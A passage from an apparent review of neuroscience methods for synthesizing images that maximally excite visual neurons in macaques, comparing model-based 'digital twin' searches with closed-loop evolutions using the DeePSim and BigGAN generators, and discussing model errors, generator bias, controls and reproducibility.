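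Control was looser when the target was a mixture of sites. Over four experiments in three monkeys, the intended change averaged $2.7\sigma$, about 2.5 times the side effect of a single image. The side effect was therefore roughly $1.1\sigma$, although the search had allowed only 0.1 to $0.5\sigma$. The model ranked the directions from easy to hard fairly well, but it generally predicted larger changes than the monkeys' neurons produced. Preliminary attempts to lower a site's activity had weaker effects than attempts to raise it.

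### How the search exploits the model's errors

Overprediction of this kind is what one should expect from optimizing a model. The twin's prediction is the neuron's true average response plus an error:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

Gradient ascent raises the twin's predicted response, which is the sum of the neuron's actual response $f$ and the twin's error $\varepsilon$. Increasing $\varepsilon$ raises this sum as much as increasing $f$ by the same amount, so the final image tends to be one for which the twin's prediction is too high. In the worst case, the neuron barely fires even though the predicted response is very large.

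Suppose a neuron responds to each of 1.2 million photographs at 20 spikes per second, and the fitted model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The highest predicted response will then be about 44 spikes per second. In a real screen it would be lower, because similar photographs share errors. But gradient ascent isn't limited to existing photographs, and it can raise the prediction by changing an image in ways that increase the model's error.

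In an evolution experiment on a real neuron, noise inflates the measured response to the winning image for the same reason, but the experimenter can show the image again and record a fresh response. Rerunning a fitted model on its winning image repeats the same error. The model's accuracy on held-out photographs is only limited evidence that its prediction for that image is right, because the search may end at an image quite unlike any photograph.

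Looking at an image is also not enough to tell whether a twin's prediction is correct. Gaziv and colleagues made nearly imperceptible changes to images, and IT sites responded strongly to them. Many people would suspect a model error if a twin predicted a huge response to such a small change.

An AI researcher who maximizes a unit in a network avoids this problem, because the search uses the unit's own activation instead of a model of it. A neuroscientist who uses a fitted model still has to show the image to the monkey and record from the neuron to test whether the response is as high as predicted.

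### New recordings and independent evaluators

The most direct test is to show the image to the animal and record from the same neuron, which requires finding that neuron again. The Baylor team matched cells across days with three-dimensional scans of the tissue, and Gaziv's group returned to the same sites on the second day. Karantzas and colleagues removed their probes after recording from monkeys, which makes it hard to find the same cells later. They cited earlier experiments as evidence that MEIs work in animals and checked their own twins in two other ways.

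The researchers first tested the twin on photographs they had kept out of the fit. For each neuron, the photograph that the twin ranked highest had usually drawn one of the neuron's strongest recorded responses. This confirms that the twin can pick out effective photographs, but it doesn't test whether synthesized images are effective too.

Each most exciting input (MEI) was also tested on an evaluator, a second model of the same neuron that was not used to make the image. If the MEI depends on an error specific to the first model, the evaluator should predict an unremarkable response. If both models predict a strong response, the image is more likely to contain something that drives the neuron.

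Checking an MEI with a second model works only if the two models make different errors. In V1, the group had adjusted the core to the recordings, so they could train another core with the same architecture from a different starting point and fit new readouts. In V4, the core was a fixed ResNet50, so training the twin again would have produced new readouts on the same image features. If one of those features responded to a fine texture that the V4 neuron ignores, and the readout gave that feature a large weight, an MEI full of that texture would get a high score from the original twin and probably from the retrained one too. Their agreement would not be evidence that the neuron responds to the image.

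The group therefore built the V4 evaluator from a different kind of network, which uses attention to select where in the image to read out features, and trained the whole network on the neural data. They compared its prediction for each MEI with its predictions for 200,000 naturalistic images of matched size and contrast. In both areas, the MEIs consistently ranked near the top.

That is decent evidence against errors specific to one core. It's weaker evidence about the neuron than a new recording would be, because the evaluator learned from the same responses to the same kinds of images. If those data lack something, such as the effect of a pattern that photographs never contain, both models may make the same error.

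### How accurate a twin has to be

Before making any images, Karantzas and colleagues dropped the neurons that their twins predicted badly. They kept a neuron if its predicted responses to held-out images had a correlation above 0.4 with its average recorded responses. This left 443 of 453 neurons in V1 (98%) but only 205 of 394 in V4 (52%).

The threshold is fairly lenient, because at a correlation of 0.4 a straight-line fit to the predictions explains only 16% of the variance in the averaged responses. Almost half of the V4 neurons still fell below the threshold.

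A reviewer for eLife, which published the paper, thought the V4 failure rate was high enough to cast doubt on the V4 results. The reviewer compared it with an 84% pass rate in V1, which is lower than the published figure. The reviewer also asked whether accuracy would fall further in the temporal lobe, and noted that the test images could not validate predictions for the much larger set the group had screened with the twins.

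In reply, the group attributed the lower rate to the greater complexity of V4 tuning and to missing context, since they had cropped the images and the model did not account for the order in which the monkey saw them. They argued that leaving out the badly predicted neurons protected the results, and that they wanted to find a response pattern that held across neurons, areas and species rather than maximize accuracy. They also pointed to the evaluator as a check on predictions beyond the test images. They revised the text without adding analyses, and the reviewer accepted the revision.

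The reply is reasonable for the 205 neurons that passed, but it doesn't show that those neurons represent V4 as a whole. A neuron passes if features from ResNet50 can describe it, so the sample may resemble ResNet50 more than V4 does. The group found that the model's accuracy was only weakly related to how selective a neuron was, so they are unlikely to have systematically discarded the most selective cells. They could not make the same check for preferences that the model misses entirely.

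The results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that a model can still be useful in the temporal lobe. But they had picked sites with reliable visual responses, and success varied with the animal and the reliability of its sites.

### Making errors harder to exploit

Researchers can also make the search less likely to run into a model's errors. The Baylor team averaged the gradient over four networks trained from different random starts, so that an error in one network would have less influence on the image unless the others shared it. The team also blurred the image after each step because gradient ascent often produces fine-grained noise.

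DeepTune, which Abbasi-Asl and colleagues introduced in 2018 for V4 neurons, relies more heavily on agreement between models. It fits several models to each neuron and keeps only the image content that stays stable across them. For example, it keeps a curved contour that raises every model's prediction but drops a speckle that raises only one's. As with the evaluator, the models have to differ where errors could arise, because several readouts on one fixed core could all reproduce an error in that core.

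More recent methods restrict the search to images that look natural. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures, and it can create a new picture from pure noise by removing the noise in many steps. To make an MEI, the researcher adds the twin's gradient at each step, which shifts the picture toward a higher predicted response.

Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, developed this approach for macaque V4, where they needed deeper twins than in early visual areas. They worried that plain gradient ascent would overfit to the quirks of these deeper models. Their diffusion images generalized better to twins with other architectures and took 4.7 times less computing, which matters when the images have to be ready for the next recording session. However, a diffusion model is strongly biased by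 its training pictures, so some of what appears in the image may come from that bias.

When synthesized images look natural, it can be easy to miss that they have had no independent test. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used BrainDiVE, a diffusion method for regions of the human brain, to make 200 images for each group of areas. It displayed the five that ranked highest under the same model that had guided their synthesis. These images showed the categories that earlier research had linked to those areas, which is some support for the model, but the ranking could not have exposed an error in it.

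*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a similar success without diffusion. Images optimized for V4 had curves two to three times the scale of the patterns for V1, and every run for a face-selective area produced facial features. This shows that the model has learned some well-known facts about the visual system. Images for an area with unknown preferences could not be checked against such facts.

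### Comparing twins with evolutions

A twin needs a large recording before it can produce any images, but one recording covers all the neurons at once. In the 2026 experiments, a monkey completed up to 1,400 trials of 2.1 seconds in a day, or about 49 minutes of steady fixation, which gave up to 20,000 responses per neuron. An evolution usually needs far fewer presentations, but they all go to one site or one array. For a single site, an evolution is therefore often quicker, and it produces a result within the session. Separate evolutions would be infeasible for the 2,000 neurons that the Baylor team recorded in each mouse.

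A twin also lets researchers reuse the data. Without another recording, they can repeat a search with a new constraint, screen a million photographs, or test a verbal description of what a neuron prefers. An evolution provides only the responses to the images it visited, most of them close to its path.

Noise can misdirect an evolution at every generation. Fitting a twin averages the noise over thousands of images, though some remains in the fitted weights as part of the twin's fixed error. The search that follows has no noise.

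An evolution requires few assumptions about how the neuron works. Ponce and colleagues needed only a generator that could produce images their cells responded to, and recordings that stayed stable for a few hours. When they showed an evolved image again and the response was still high, an error in a model of the neuron couldn't explain the result. Using a twin also requires assuming that its core contains the right features, that what it learned from photographs holds for synthetic images, and that the neuron will respond the same way on the day of the test. But the search isn't limited to images a generator can produce, and it can change any pixel.

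The 2019 monkey experiments can't settle which method finds stronger stimuli, because Ponce's group worked mainly in IT and Bashivan's in V4, and the two groups used different natural images for comparison. A fair test would run both methods on the same neurons with the same contrast limits, then show the best images from each method again to compare the responses.

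## How much of the image comes from the generator

In an evolution, a neuron's firing can only select among pictures that the generator can draw. The generator turns a code $z$ into a picture $G(z)$, and the search maximizes the neuron's response $f(G(z))$, so the result depends on both $G$ and $f$. Some of the pictures the generator can draw have codes so far from the usual starting codes that a search of a few thousand presentations will almost never reach them. A reader who sees only the final picture can't tell that they were missed.

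### What DeePSim and BigGAN can draw

In their 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce compared DeePSim with BigGAN, a generator that makes realistic pictures of objects. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which means it was trained to make pictures that a second network could not tell from real photographs. Its code has 256 numbers, compared with DeePSim's 4,096. Half of BigGAN's numbers specify an object category or a blend of categories, and the other half control details such as the object's pose and size.

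DeePSim's training also used a second network of this kind, alongside the task of reconstructing photographs. Rose and colleagues argue that this combination makes DeePSim more expressive than an ordinary GAN. It can even produce scrambled photographs or ones with inverted colors.

A reconstruction test measures this range. The researcher takes a photograph $I$ and looks for the code whose picture is closest to it:

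$$z_I = \arg\min_z D(G(z), I)$$

Here $D$ is some measure of the difference between two pictures. When Wang and Ponce ran this test on random photographs, DeePSim reproduced them much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tended to draw an object whatever the target was.

A poor reconstruction may also result from the optimizer failing to find the right code. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, improved the search for BigGAN codes and reduced the average distance to ImageNet targets from 0.189 to 0.162, without changing the generator. Some of the error that had looked like a limit of BigGAN therefore came from the search. A good reconstruction is easier to interpret because it proves that a suitable code exists.

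BigGAN has the advantage in realism. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the averages and covariances of the features that a classification network computes from two collections of images, and it is zero when they match. Wang and Ponce measured each collection's distance from ImageNet photographs:

| Collection | FID from ImageNet |
|---|---|
| BigGAN, codes for the 1,000 trained categories | about 10 |
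| THINGS (photographs of objects) | 21.8 |
| COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) | 43.6 |
| BigGAN, random category codes | about 44 |
| DeePSim, random codes | about 197 |
| Pink noise | about 380 |
| White noise | about 416 |

DeePSim's random pictures are about halfway between photographs and noise. BigGAN's FID is 10 when its codes name a real category and 44 when the category codes are random. An evolution can also move away from the trained categories, so its pictures may be less realistic than an FID of 10 suggests. FID measures the pictures a generator makes when they aren't being optimized for a neuron, so it is a poor guide to the best picture the generator could make for a particular neuron.

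DeePSim's wider range helped when the targets were artificial units. It produced higher activations than BigGAN in every layer that Wang and Ponce tested, even the last, whose units stand for object categories. They attribute the last-layer result to these networks' known bias toward texture, so it may reflect the units as much as the generators. In monkeys, the two generators did about equally well in posterior IT, but not in V1 or V4.

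### Directions that change the picture

A code of 4,096 numbers doesn't give DeePSim 4,096 useful ways to vary a picture. In their 2021 paper, Wang and Ponce measured how much a picture changes when its code moves a short distance in each direction. They used a distance called LPIPS, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in the first layers of a trained network and roughly follows human judgments of similarity. For a small step $\delta$ away from the code $z$,

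$$D^2\big(G(z), G(z+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H(z)\,\delta$$

$H(z)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the squared distance. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the code space, and their eigenvalues measure how fast the picture changes along each one. In the generators studied, the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. The picture changed a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most.

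The table shows how many directions are needed to account for a given share of the sum of all the eigenvalues.

| Generator | Length of code | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeePSim | 4,096 | 297 | 502 | 661 |
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 53 | 149 |

The usual figure of about 500 useful dimensions for DeePSim corresponds to the 99.9% column. When Wang and Ponce restricted a search on AlexNet units to 500 dimensions, the highest activations were no lower than with all 4,096.

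Testing random directions can easily miss this structure. A random step mixes all the eigenvectors, so it changes the picture at a rate close to the average eigenvalue. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the variance of this rate is only $2/(n+2)$ times the variance of the eigenvalues, a factor of about 1/2,000 for DeePSim. Almost every random step therefore seems to change the picture equally fast.

Wang and Ponce call the directions with tiny eigenvalues a "null" space. They asked 185 people to look for changes in pictures from four generators, including BigGAN but not DeePSim. For the ten directions with the smallest eigenvalues, 48.5% reported seeing any change, compared with 93.5% for the ten with the largest, even though the steps along the largest were 5 to 10 times shorter. Gaziv and colleagues found that IT sites can respond strongly to nearly imperceptible changes, so a change that people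 can't see may still affect a neuron. For DeePSim, the evidence that the other 3,600 dimensions can be ignored comes from LPIPS and from searches, not from a direct test of what neurons detect.

### Why codes should not be compared directly

Imagine a generator whose code has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and whose picture consists of two patches. The left patch differs from mid-gray by $10a$ units of brightness and the right patch by $0.01b$. The squared difference between two pictures is then $100\,(\Delta a)^2 + 0.0001\,(\Delta b)^2$, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 200 and 0.0002. Compare three codes:

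| Code $(a, b)$ | Left patch | Right patch | Distance from first code | Angle from first code | Difference from first picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0° | 0 |
| (1, −3) | 10 | −0.03 | 6 | 143° | 0.06 |
| (2, 3) | 20 | 0.03 | 1 | 15° | 10 |

The codes (1, 3) and (1, −3) point in nearly opposite directions but give almost the same picture. The code (2, 3) is much closer to (1, 3), yet it makes the left patch twice as far from gray.

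The problem is severe in DeePSim because so many of its dimensions have little visible effect. Suppose two evolutions end with codes that match exactly in the 500 visible dimensions but have drifted independently in the other 3,596. If values are of similar size in all dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the codes will be about $500/4{,}096 = 0.12$. The pictures are nearly identical, yet the angle between their codes is 83 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected for unrelated codes.

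Researchers can compare the pictures, or remove the null dimensions before comparing codes. Removing them is practical because roughly the same directions matter throughout the space. Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors from one location in DeePSim's space and measured their effects at another. On a log scale, these effects had an average correlation of 0.98 with the local eigenvalues.

The two-patch generator can also mislead someone who looks only at the pictures. Suppose a neuron responds to the sum of the two patches' brightnesses. Raising $a$ by 1 brightens the left patch by 10 units, but raising $b$ by 1 brightens the right patch by only 0.01. A search that takes similar steps in $a$ and $b$ will end with a bright left patch and a still-gray right patch. This difference comes entirely from the generator, but an observer would probably conclude that the neuron ignores the right side.

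Real generators favor some changes over others in the same way. In the part of BigGAN's code that controls variation within a category, moving along the directions with the largest eigenvalues turns an animal's head or changes an object's size and apparent distance. Directions with smaller eigenvalues change shading and background. The eigenvalues became more equal when Wang and Ponce shuffled the generators' weights, so the differences between them come partly from training. If an evolution in BigGAN settles on a particular head direction but leaves the background unchanged, this is weak evidence that the background doesn't affect the neuron's response.

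### Starting points and default pictures

The starting pictures also affect the result of a search. The 2019 evolutions began with gray textures, so the tan, pink and orange areas in the final pictures can't have come from them. The colors could still be ones that DeePSim produces easily when a code moves away from those textures.

In the 2026 experiments, both generators started from 30 codes of small length. DeePSim produced shapeless textures from them, but in one example BigGAN started with a well-formed shape like an alpaca. BigGAN produces objects before the neuron influences the search, so an object in its final picture is not evidence that the neuron needed one. BigGAN's first pictures also evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's in V1, V4 and posterior IT. In the alpaca example, the search ended with a birdlike creature on grass in BigGAN and a curved brown surface in DeePSim, and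 the two pictures evoked similar firing at the recording site.

The optimizer's step size also has to suit the generator. Wang and Ponce used an initial step size of 3.0 for DeePSim but only 0.06 to 0.4 for BigGAN, a range they chose by testing artificial units before they recorded from monkeys. Without this adjustment, a poor result with BigGAN might have been caused by the wrong step size.

Some generators also produce defects that recur across images. Ponce and colleagues noticed that DeePSim sometimes produced a patch with a stereotyped shape at the center right of the image. The patch appeared in two of the three evolutions they displayed for unit Ri-10. They identified it as an artifact because it appeared in the same place in many contexts, including some simulated evolutions without a monkey. They considered it easy to recognize and harmless to their interpretations.

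Ignoring the patch because of its position is reasonable for most of the animals. Their electrodes were in the right hemisphere, which mainly receives signals from the left half of the visual field, so the patch was on the less important side of the picture. But monkey Jo's electrodes were in the left hemisphere, so the patch would have appeared on the more important side, and its position alone would not justify ignoring it.

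### Controls and what they rule out

**Reconstructing target images** tests whether a generator could have produced something that is missing from the results. The absence of hands from the evolved pictures means little unless the generator can produce hands. Ponce and colleagues looked for codes that reproduced pictures from outside DeePSim's training set, including a monkey's face, a ceramic jar and the abstract shapes that other laboratories had used in V4 and IT. They also used these pictures as targets for the constructed "neurons" in their test of the genetic algorithm. DeePSim could produce approximate versions of the pictures, but the researchers used only a handful of targets and judged the results by eye.

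**Stylized images** separate the generator's style from the content of a picture. An evolved picture may not look like a face because the neuron can respond strongly without one, or because DeePSim blurs and distorts everything it draws. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, needed to distinguish these explanations before asking people what they saw in evolved pictures. They used the generator to make the closest versions it could of ordinary images, as in the reconstruction test. A stylized face has DeePSim's distortions, but its content comes from a photograph of a face rather than from a neuron.

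Bardon and colleagues made ten stylized faces and ten other stylized images. The other images were an abstract drawing and one image from each of nine categories, such as chairs, dogs and fruit. If people recognize the stylized faces but not the evolved pictures, the style alone can't explain why the evolved pictures don't look like faces. If they recognize neither, the experiment provides no evidence about the neurons.

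Stylized images are only partly comparable to evolved ones. The optimizer that makes a stylized image has an exact target and no noise, whereas an evolution is guided only by spike counts. A face might therefore be easy for the generator to draw but hard for an evolution to reach. Experimenters could also show a neuron both the original photographs and their stylized versions to measure how much the generator's style reduces its firing.

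**Images evolved for other neurons** can serve as a control because they share the same generator, optimizer and starting codes. Bardon and colleagues compared 39 pictures evolved for neurons that strongly preferred faces with 47 evolved for neurons that responded more to other objects. A feature common in the first set but rare in the second probably depends on the neurons. If a feature is common in both, it may come from the generator, or it may be something that many IT neurons prefer.

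Neighboring neurons are a poor choice for this control because they tend to have similar preferences, so Ponce and colleagues compared pictures evolved for different neurons only when the neurons came from different animals. A stricter control replaces the neuron's responses with random scores, so everything in the resulting images must come from the generator, the optimizer and the starting codes.

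To test whether the starting point matters, Xiao and Kreiman repeated their searches on artificial units from ten other sets of random codes. The final activations varied by less than 10% (one standard deviation) and were on average no higher or lower than with the original codes. Starting from photographs that barely activated a unit worked about as well as starting from random codes. The random start therefore has little effect on how strongly the final image activates a unit, at least without noise. The final images still differed in their pixels. Every search used the same generator, so any bias in the generator would affect all of them.

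**A second generator** can reveal such a bias. If DeePSim and BigGAN both produce an orange-red spot in the same place for one site, the spot is unlikely to be a quirk of either generator. However, both were trained on ImageNet, so their agreement can't rule out an effect of those shared photographs.

### Animal-like pictures and ImageNet

ImageNet contains many photographs of animals, so when an evolved picture looks like a monkey or a dog, the resemblance might come from the generator's training rather than the neuron.

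The image evolved for unit Ri-17 was a pink shape with a dark outline, two dark circles and a dark vertical line between them. Ponce and colleagues compared AlexNet's activations for this image with its activations for 100,300 photographs, nearly all from ImageNet. The nine most similar photographs showed cats, dogs and monkeys. A related objection is that animals might have topped the list only because the collection had so many of them, so the researchers also examined the least similar photographs. Those showed places, rectilinear textures and objects with long, straight edges, but no animals.

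This comparison answers the worry about the collection of photographs well. If animals were among the closest matches only because they were common in the collection, they should have been common among the worst matches too. But it doesn't answer the worry about the generator. If DeePSim tended to draw rounded, animal-like shapes for any neuron, those shapes would still resemble cats more than buildings, and the two lists would look the same as they do now. The measure of similarity also isn't independent of the generator, because it uses the AlexNet layer that DeePSim learned to turn back into pictures.

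The results from monkey Y1 are better evidence against a generator bias. Most neurons on that animal's array preferred photographs of places. With the same generator and the same kind of starting textures, their evolved pictures most resembled photographs with labels such as "espresso maker", "whiskey jug" and "rock beauty" (a fish). These photographs shared long contours. DeePSim therefore doesn't draw furry faces for every neuron, and the difference between the two monkeys' pictures must have come from the recordings.

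Photographs provide a check that doesn't involve the generator. Among 2,550 natural images, Ri-17 responded most to monkeys, dogs and humans. This supports the view that the animal-like features in its evolved picture contributed to the neuron's response.

However, people also often chose the label "dog" for Bardon's control images, which had evolved for neurons without a preference for faces. A vaguely doglike appearance is therefore weak evidence about any one neuron, even if DeePSim can draw other things. DeePSim may tend to produce this appearance when a search moves toward rounded shapes with dark spots, or many IT neurons may favor such shapes.

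Changing the training photographs would test the objection more directly. Xiao and Kreiman used a version of DeePSim trained on Places, a collection mainly of scenes. It activated artificial units about as strongly as the ImageNet version did, both in a network trained to recognize objects and in one trained to recognize places, so strong stimuli don't depend on a generator trained on ImageNet. But the comparison measured only activations, so it doesn't establish whether the two versions produced the same features, and it didn't include neurons.

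Comparing DeePSim with BigGAN can't show how much of the image comes from the generator, because the two differ in architecture, training objective and the features they represent. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that their experiments didn't isolate which of these differences affected the neurons' responses. They do argue that DeePSim's advantage isn't just a result of its being easier to steer, since it would then have had an advantage in every area, and it had none in posterior IT. They recommend using several generators and changing one property at a time. The two versions of DeePSim would be a good start, since they share an architecture. If an IT site evolved the same pink shape with dark spots in both, the shape would be unlikely to come from the animals in ImageNet.

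## Whether runs, days and generators agree

A single evolution ends with one picture, and chance may have decided many of its details. Experimenters can check by repeating the search at the same site with the same generator, repeating it on another day, or repeating it with a different generator. If the final pictures disagree, there are several possible reasons:

| Reason | What happens | Where it can appear | How to test for it |
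|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random spike counts and random changes to the codes send the searches along different paths | Any repetition | Show both final pictures again many times |
| Drift | The electrode picks up different cells, or the cells change | Mostly between days | Show the same fixed images in both sessions |
| Invariance | The neuron responds equally well to many versions of one pattern, and each search stops at one of them | Any repetition | Show pictures in between: the response stays high |
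| Several peaks | The neuron responds strongly to two unlike patterns | Any repetition | Show pictures in between: the response drops |
| Generator artifact | The generator adds details that don't affect the neuron | Mostly between generators | Run the search without a neuron |

Agreement between runs can also be misleading, because two runs with DeePSim may share a detail that DeePSim produces for any neuron, such as its recurring patch at the center right.

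*Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes how methods that move a single point through the stimulus space can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the firing rate even though a stronger stimulus exists elsewhere. Genetic algorithms are less prone to this because they spread their candidates widely. CMA-ES moves one center, so repeated runs may matter more for it than for the 2019 genetic algorithm.

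### Repeats with the same generator

Ponce and colleagues ran three evolutions for unit Ri-10 on different days. Each time, the final picture showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, round, pink or brown region with several small dark spots. The object was always toward the left, the more important side for this site. They called the pictures "similar by eye, but not identical" and suggested that the differences came from invariance, noisy responses or random turns in the search.

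To check for drift, they compared each site's preferences for categories of images on different days. The correlation was above 0.89 for every site whose evolutions they compared across days. This rules out a large change in what the electrode was recording. It is weaker evidence that the electrode was still recording the same cell, because neighboring cells often prefer the same categories. Rose and colleagues found that some of their electrodes recorded a single cell for a few days and then lost it.

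Artificial units don't drift, and their responses can be free of noise, but Xiao and Kreiman's searches from different random starts still ended with different pictures for the same unit. So differences like those between the Ri-10 pictures could arise even with a perfectly stable neuron.

Xiao and Kreiman also blended the codes of two such pictures in small steps and measured the unit's activation at each step. The blends activated the units more than most ImageNet photographs did. In the two deepest layers they tested, however, the halfway picture activated the unit less than either original did. The researchers suggested that the strongly activating pictures might form either separate groups or one connected group, curved so that a straight line between two members passes outside it.

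Lower contrast may explain part of the drop. If two codes of equal length are at right angles, the code halfway between them is 71% as long, which usually lowers the picture's contrast. A path that kept the length constant would better test whether a unit has one peak or several.

Features recurred at other sites in the 2019 experiments. The images evolved for unit Ge-15 repeatedly contained a black dot just left of the fixation point on a tan background, and those for Jo-21 a small dark shape in the half of the picture opposite the recorded hemisphere. The two images for Jo-6 were less consistent. One contained something like a whole body, and the other contained a larger part of a body.

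Ponce and colleagues tested this consistency on 40 evolutions, leaving out the five with the smallest changes in firing. They compared 19 pairs from the same site with 618 pairs from different animals, and used a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of pair by a single similarity score. They tried 20 scores, based on the codes, the pixels or the activations in various network layers. The best was the angle between activations in a middle layer of CaffeNet. With that score, the classifier did about as well on the monkeys' pictures as on pictures from artificial units, and the difference was not significant.

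With only 19 repeat pairs, the test could easily have missed a real difference between monkeys and artificial units. The comparison across animals is also rather easy, because one monkey's array responded most to faces and another's to places. The classifier could succeed by recognizing the array, even if neighboring sites within it all evolved much the same picture.

In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024), Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues trained monkeys to report stimulation of a spot in IT. They then evolved altered images that made the monkeys report stimulation when there was none. When they repeated the full procedure with the same starting image, cortical position and stimulation intensity, the two runs converged on similar images in each animal. This supports the reliability of image evolution in general, although the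 search relied on the monkeys' choices rather than a recorded neuron's firing.

None of these monkey experiments cleanly separates the effect of a second run from the effect of a second day. An experimenter could do so by running two DeePSim searches from different starting codes in the same session and interleaving their images. Drift could not then explain any difference between the results.

### What pictures from different sites share

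Rose and colleagues compared evolved pictures, which they call prototypes, across visual areas and between two monkeys. They fed every picture into AlexNet and averaged the activations within groups of units. They had chosen each group in advance because its units responded more to one kind of image, such as curves, than to another, such as straight lines. The table gives these averages in standard deviations from the mean over all of a monkey's pictures, with monkey A first.

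| Group of AlexNet units | V1/V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white stripes | 0.54, 0.51 | −0.16, −0.05 | −0.37, −0.47 |
| Curves | −0.12, −0.13 | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Body parts | −0.12, −0.02 | 0.04, −0.05 | 0.09, 0.07 |
| Faces | −0.04, −0.05 | −0.03, −0.02 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Food | −0.01, −0.06 | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.11, −0.04 |
| Units picked at random | −0.06, −0.08 | −0.02, 0.06 | 0.08, 0.02 |

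The result for stripes is large and nearly identical in the two animals. It also fits what other methods have found in V1, so it is good evidence that evolutions reflect differences between areas. The result for curves is smaller but just as consistent. The result for faces is much less convincing, because the differences between areas fell just short of significance in both monkeys and, for monkey A's IT pictures, randomly chosen units scored as high as the face units. For food, the two monkeys disagree about which area scored highest.

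To see what DeePSim's pictures look like without guidance from a neuron, the group also made two sets of control pictures. They made one by shuffling the numbers in the final codes and the other by running CMA-ES toward a random target code. The codes in both sets were as long as the real ones.

They then measured complexity as the average share of wave patterns needed to rebuild a picture to various levels of accuracy, so simpler pictures score lower. The first generation had a median of 0.033. The neurons' final pictures reached 0.161 in monkey A and 0.162 in monkey B, compared with 0.224 and 0.226 for the shuffled codes and 0.196 and 0.204 for the random searches. The neurons' pictures also had fewer distinct parts, about 52 and 51, compared with 60 and 63 for the shuffled codes.

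Complexity therefore rises as a search moves away from the starting codes, but it rises less when a neuron guides the search. This difference helps separate the neuron's influence from the generator's. It doesn't identify what a particular neuron prefers, because complexity was about the same in all the areas.

An image-labeling network also assigned animal labels more often to the neurons' pictures than to the shuffled ones, which more often got plant labels. DeePSim therefore doesn't make animal-like pictures from just any code of the right length.

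The evolved pictures also resembled places where the monkeys chose to look. Rose and colleagues let the monkeys look freely at 5,223 photographs and cut out the patch each monkey looked at first. In monkey A, the evolved pictures had a median similarity of 0.47 to these patches, compared with 0.44 for the shuffled pictures. For patches the monkey had not looked at, the medians were 0.42 and 0.39. The advantage over shuffled pictures was 0.03 for both kinds of patch, so much of it is unrelated to where the monkey looked.

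### One site, two generators

In their 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce ran DeePSim and BigGAN at the same site in the same session. Each day they chose a responsive site in V1, V4 or posterior IT (PIT), usually multi-unit, and gave each generator its own CMA-ES search. They shuffled the two sets of pictures together within each generation, so an electrode shift or a lapse in the monkey's attention would affect both searches. Each picture appeared once for 100 milliseconds, and its score was the mean firing rate 50 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared.

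The analysis includes 154 of the 170 paired sessions, 90 from monkey A and 64 from monkey B. The other 16 were dropped because they had unstable recordings or fewer than 15 generations. The threshold for success was P < 0.01 for any two consecutive generations compared with the first two.

| Area | DeePSim succeeded | BigGAN succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
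| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

This criterion is harder to meet with BigGAN because its first images evoked more firing, so its later images had to exceed a higher rate. When Wang and Ponce relaxed the threshold to P < 0.05, BigGAN's overall success rate rose from 55.2% to 67.5%, while DeePSim's rose only from 74.0% to 75.3%. Many BigGAN searches had apparently increased firing by too little to pass the stricter test, although a looser test also counts more chance increases as successes.

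The final firing rates don't have this problem, because they measure the level each search reached, not how much it increased the rate. Wang and Ponce divided each final rate by the highest average rate of any generation in the session. In the 24 V4 sessions where both searches succeeded at the looser threshold, DeePSim ended at 0.90 and BigGAN at 0.78. DeePSim also ended significantly higher in V1. In the 61 PIT sessions where both succeeded at that threshold, both ended at 0.82.

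The two generators also did not differ significantly across the broader set of all PIT sessions in which at least one search succeeded. Within that set, BigGAN was slightly ahead in monkey A (P = 0.025) and about equal to the other generator in monkey B.

On average, PIT sites respond about equally to the best pictures from either generator. However, BigGAN's pictures drew significantly more firing throughout the search in more than 40% of the PIT experiments. In V1 and V4, BigGAN led in about 40% of sessions at the start, but its lead had almost disappeared after two or three generations.

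### Speed and timing

Wang and Ponce measured speed as the number of generations a successful search needed to reach 80% of its total increase in firing. DeePSim searches averaged 10.1 generations in V1, 14.3 in V4 and 22.1 in PIT. Rose and colleagues also saw slower searches in IT. In the 52 PIT sessions where both generators succeeded at the stricter threshold, BigGAN took 17.7 generations and DeePSim 22.3.

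Wang and Ponce interpret the faster searches as a sign that BigGAN's space suits PIT neurons better. That is plausible, but BigGAN's code is also much shorter, and its searches in PIT started closer to their final firing rate. Either difference might make a search faster even if the neurons had no special preference for objects.

The timing of the neurons' firing also differed between the two generators. In PIT, DeePSim's pictures drew more firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and BigGAN's drew more from 110 milliseconds onward. In V4, DeePSim's pictures drew more firing until 110 milliseconds, and then the two were about equal. The optimizer received only the average firing rate over the whole window, so it didn't select for late responses.

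Two pictures can therefore have the same score but affect a site differently. Wang and Ponce suggest that PIT responds to texture first and to object-like structure later. Differences in contrast or fine detail between the generators' pictures might also change the timing. However, BigGAN did not take the lead late in the response in V4, so an explanation based only on the pictures would have to account for the difference between areas.

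### How similar the paired pictures are

Two pictures may look different overall but share the feature that drives the neuron. At site 20 in monkey B, BigGAN evolved a dark, rounded object with an orange-red center. DeePSim evolved a patchwork of colors with a similar orange-red feature in the same place, and the two pictures evoked similar firing. In the pair with BigGAN's birdlike creature, the DeePSim picture also has a curve like the creature's neck.

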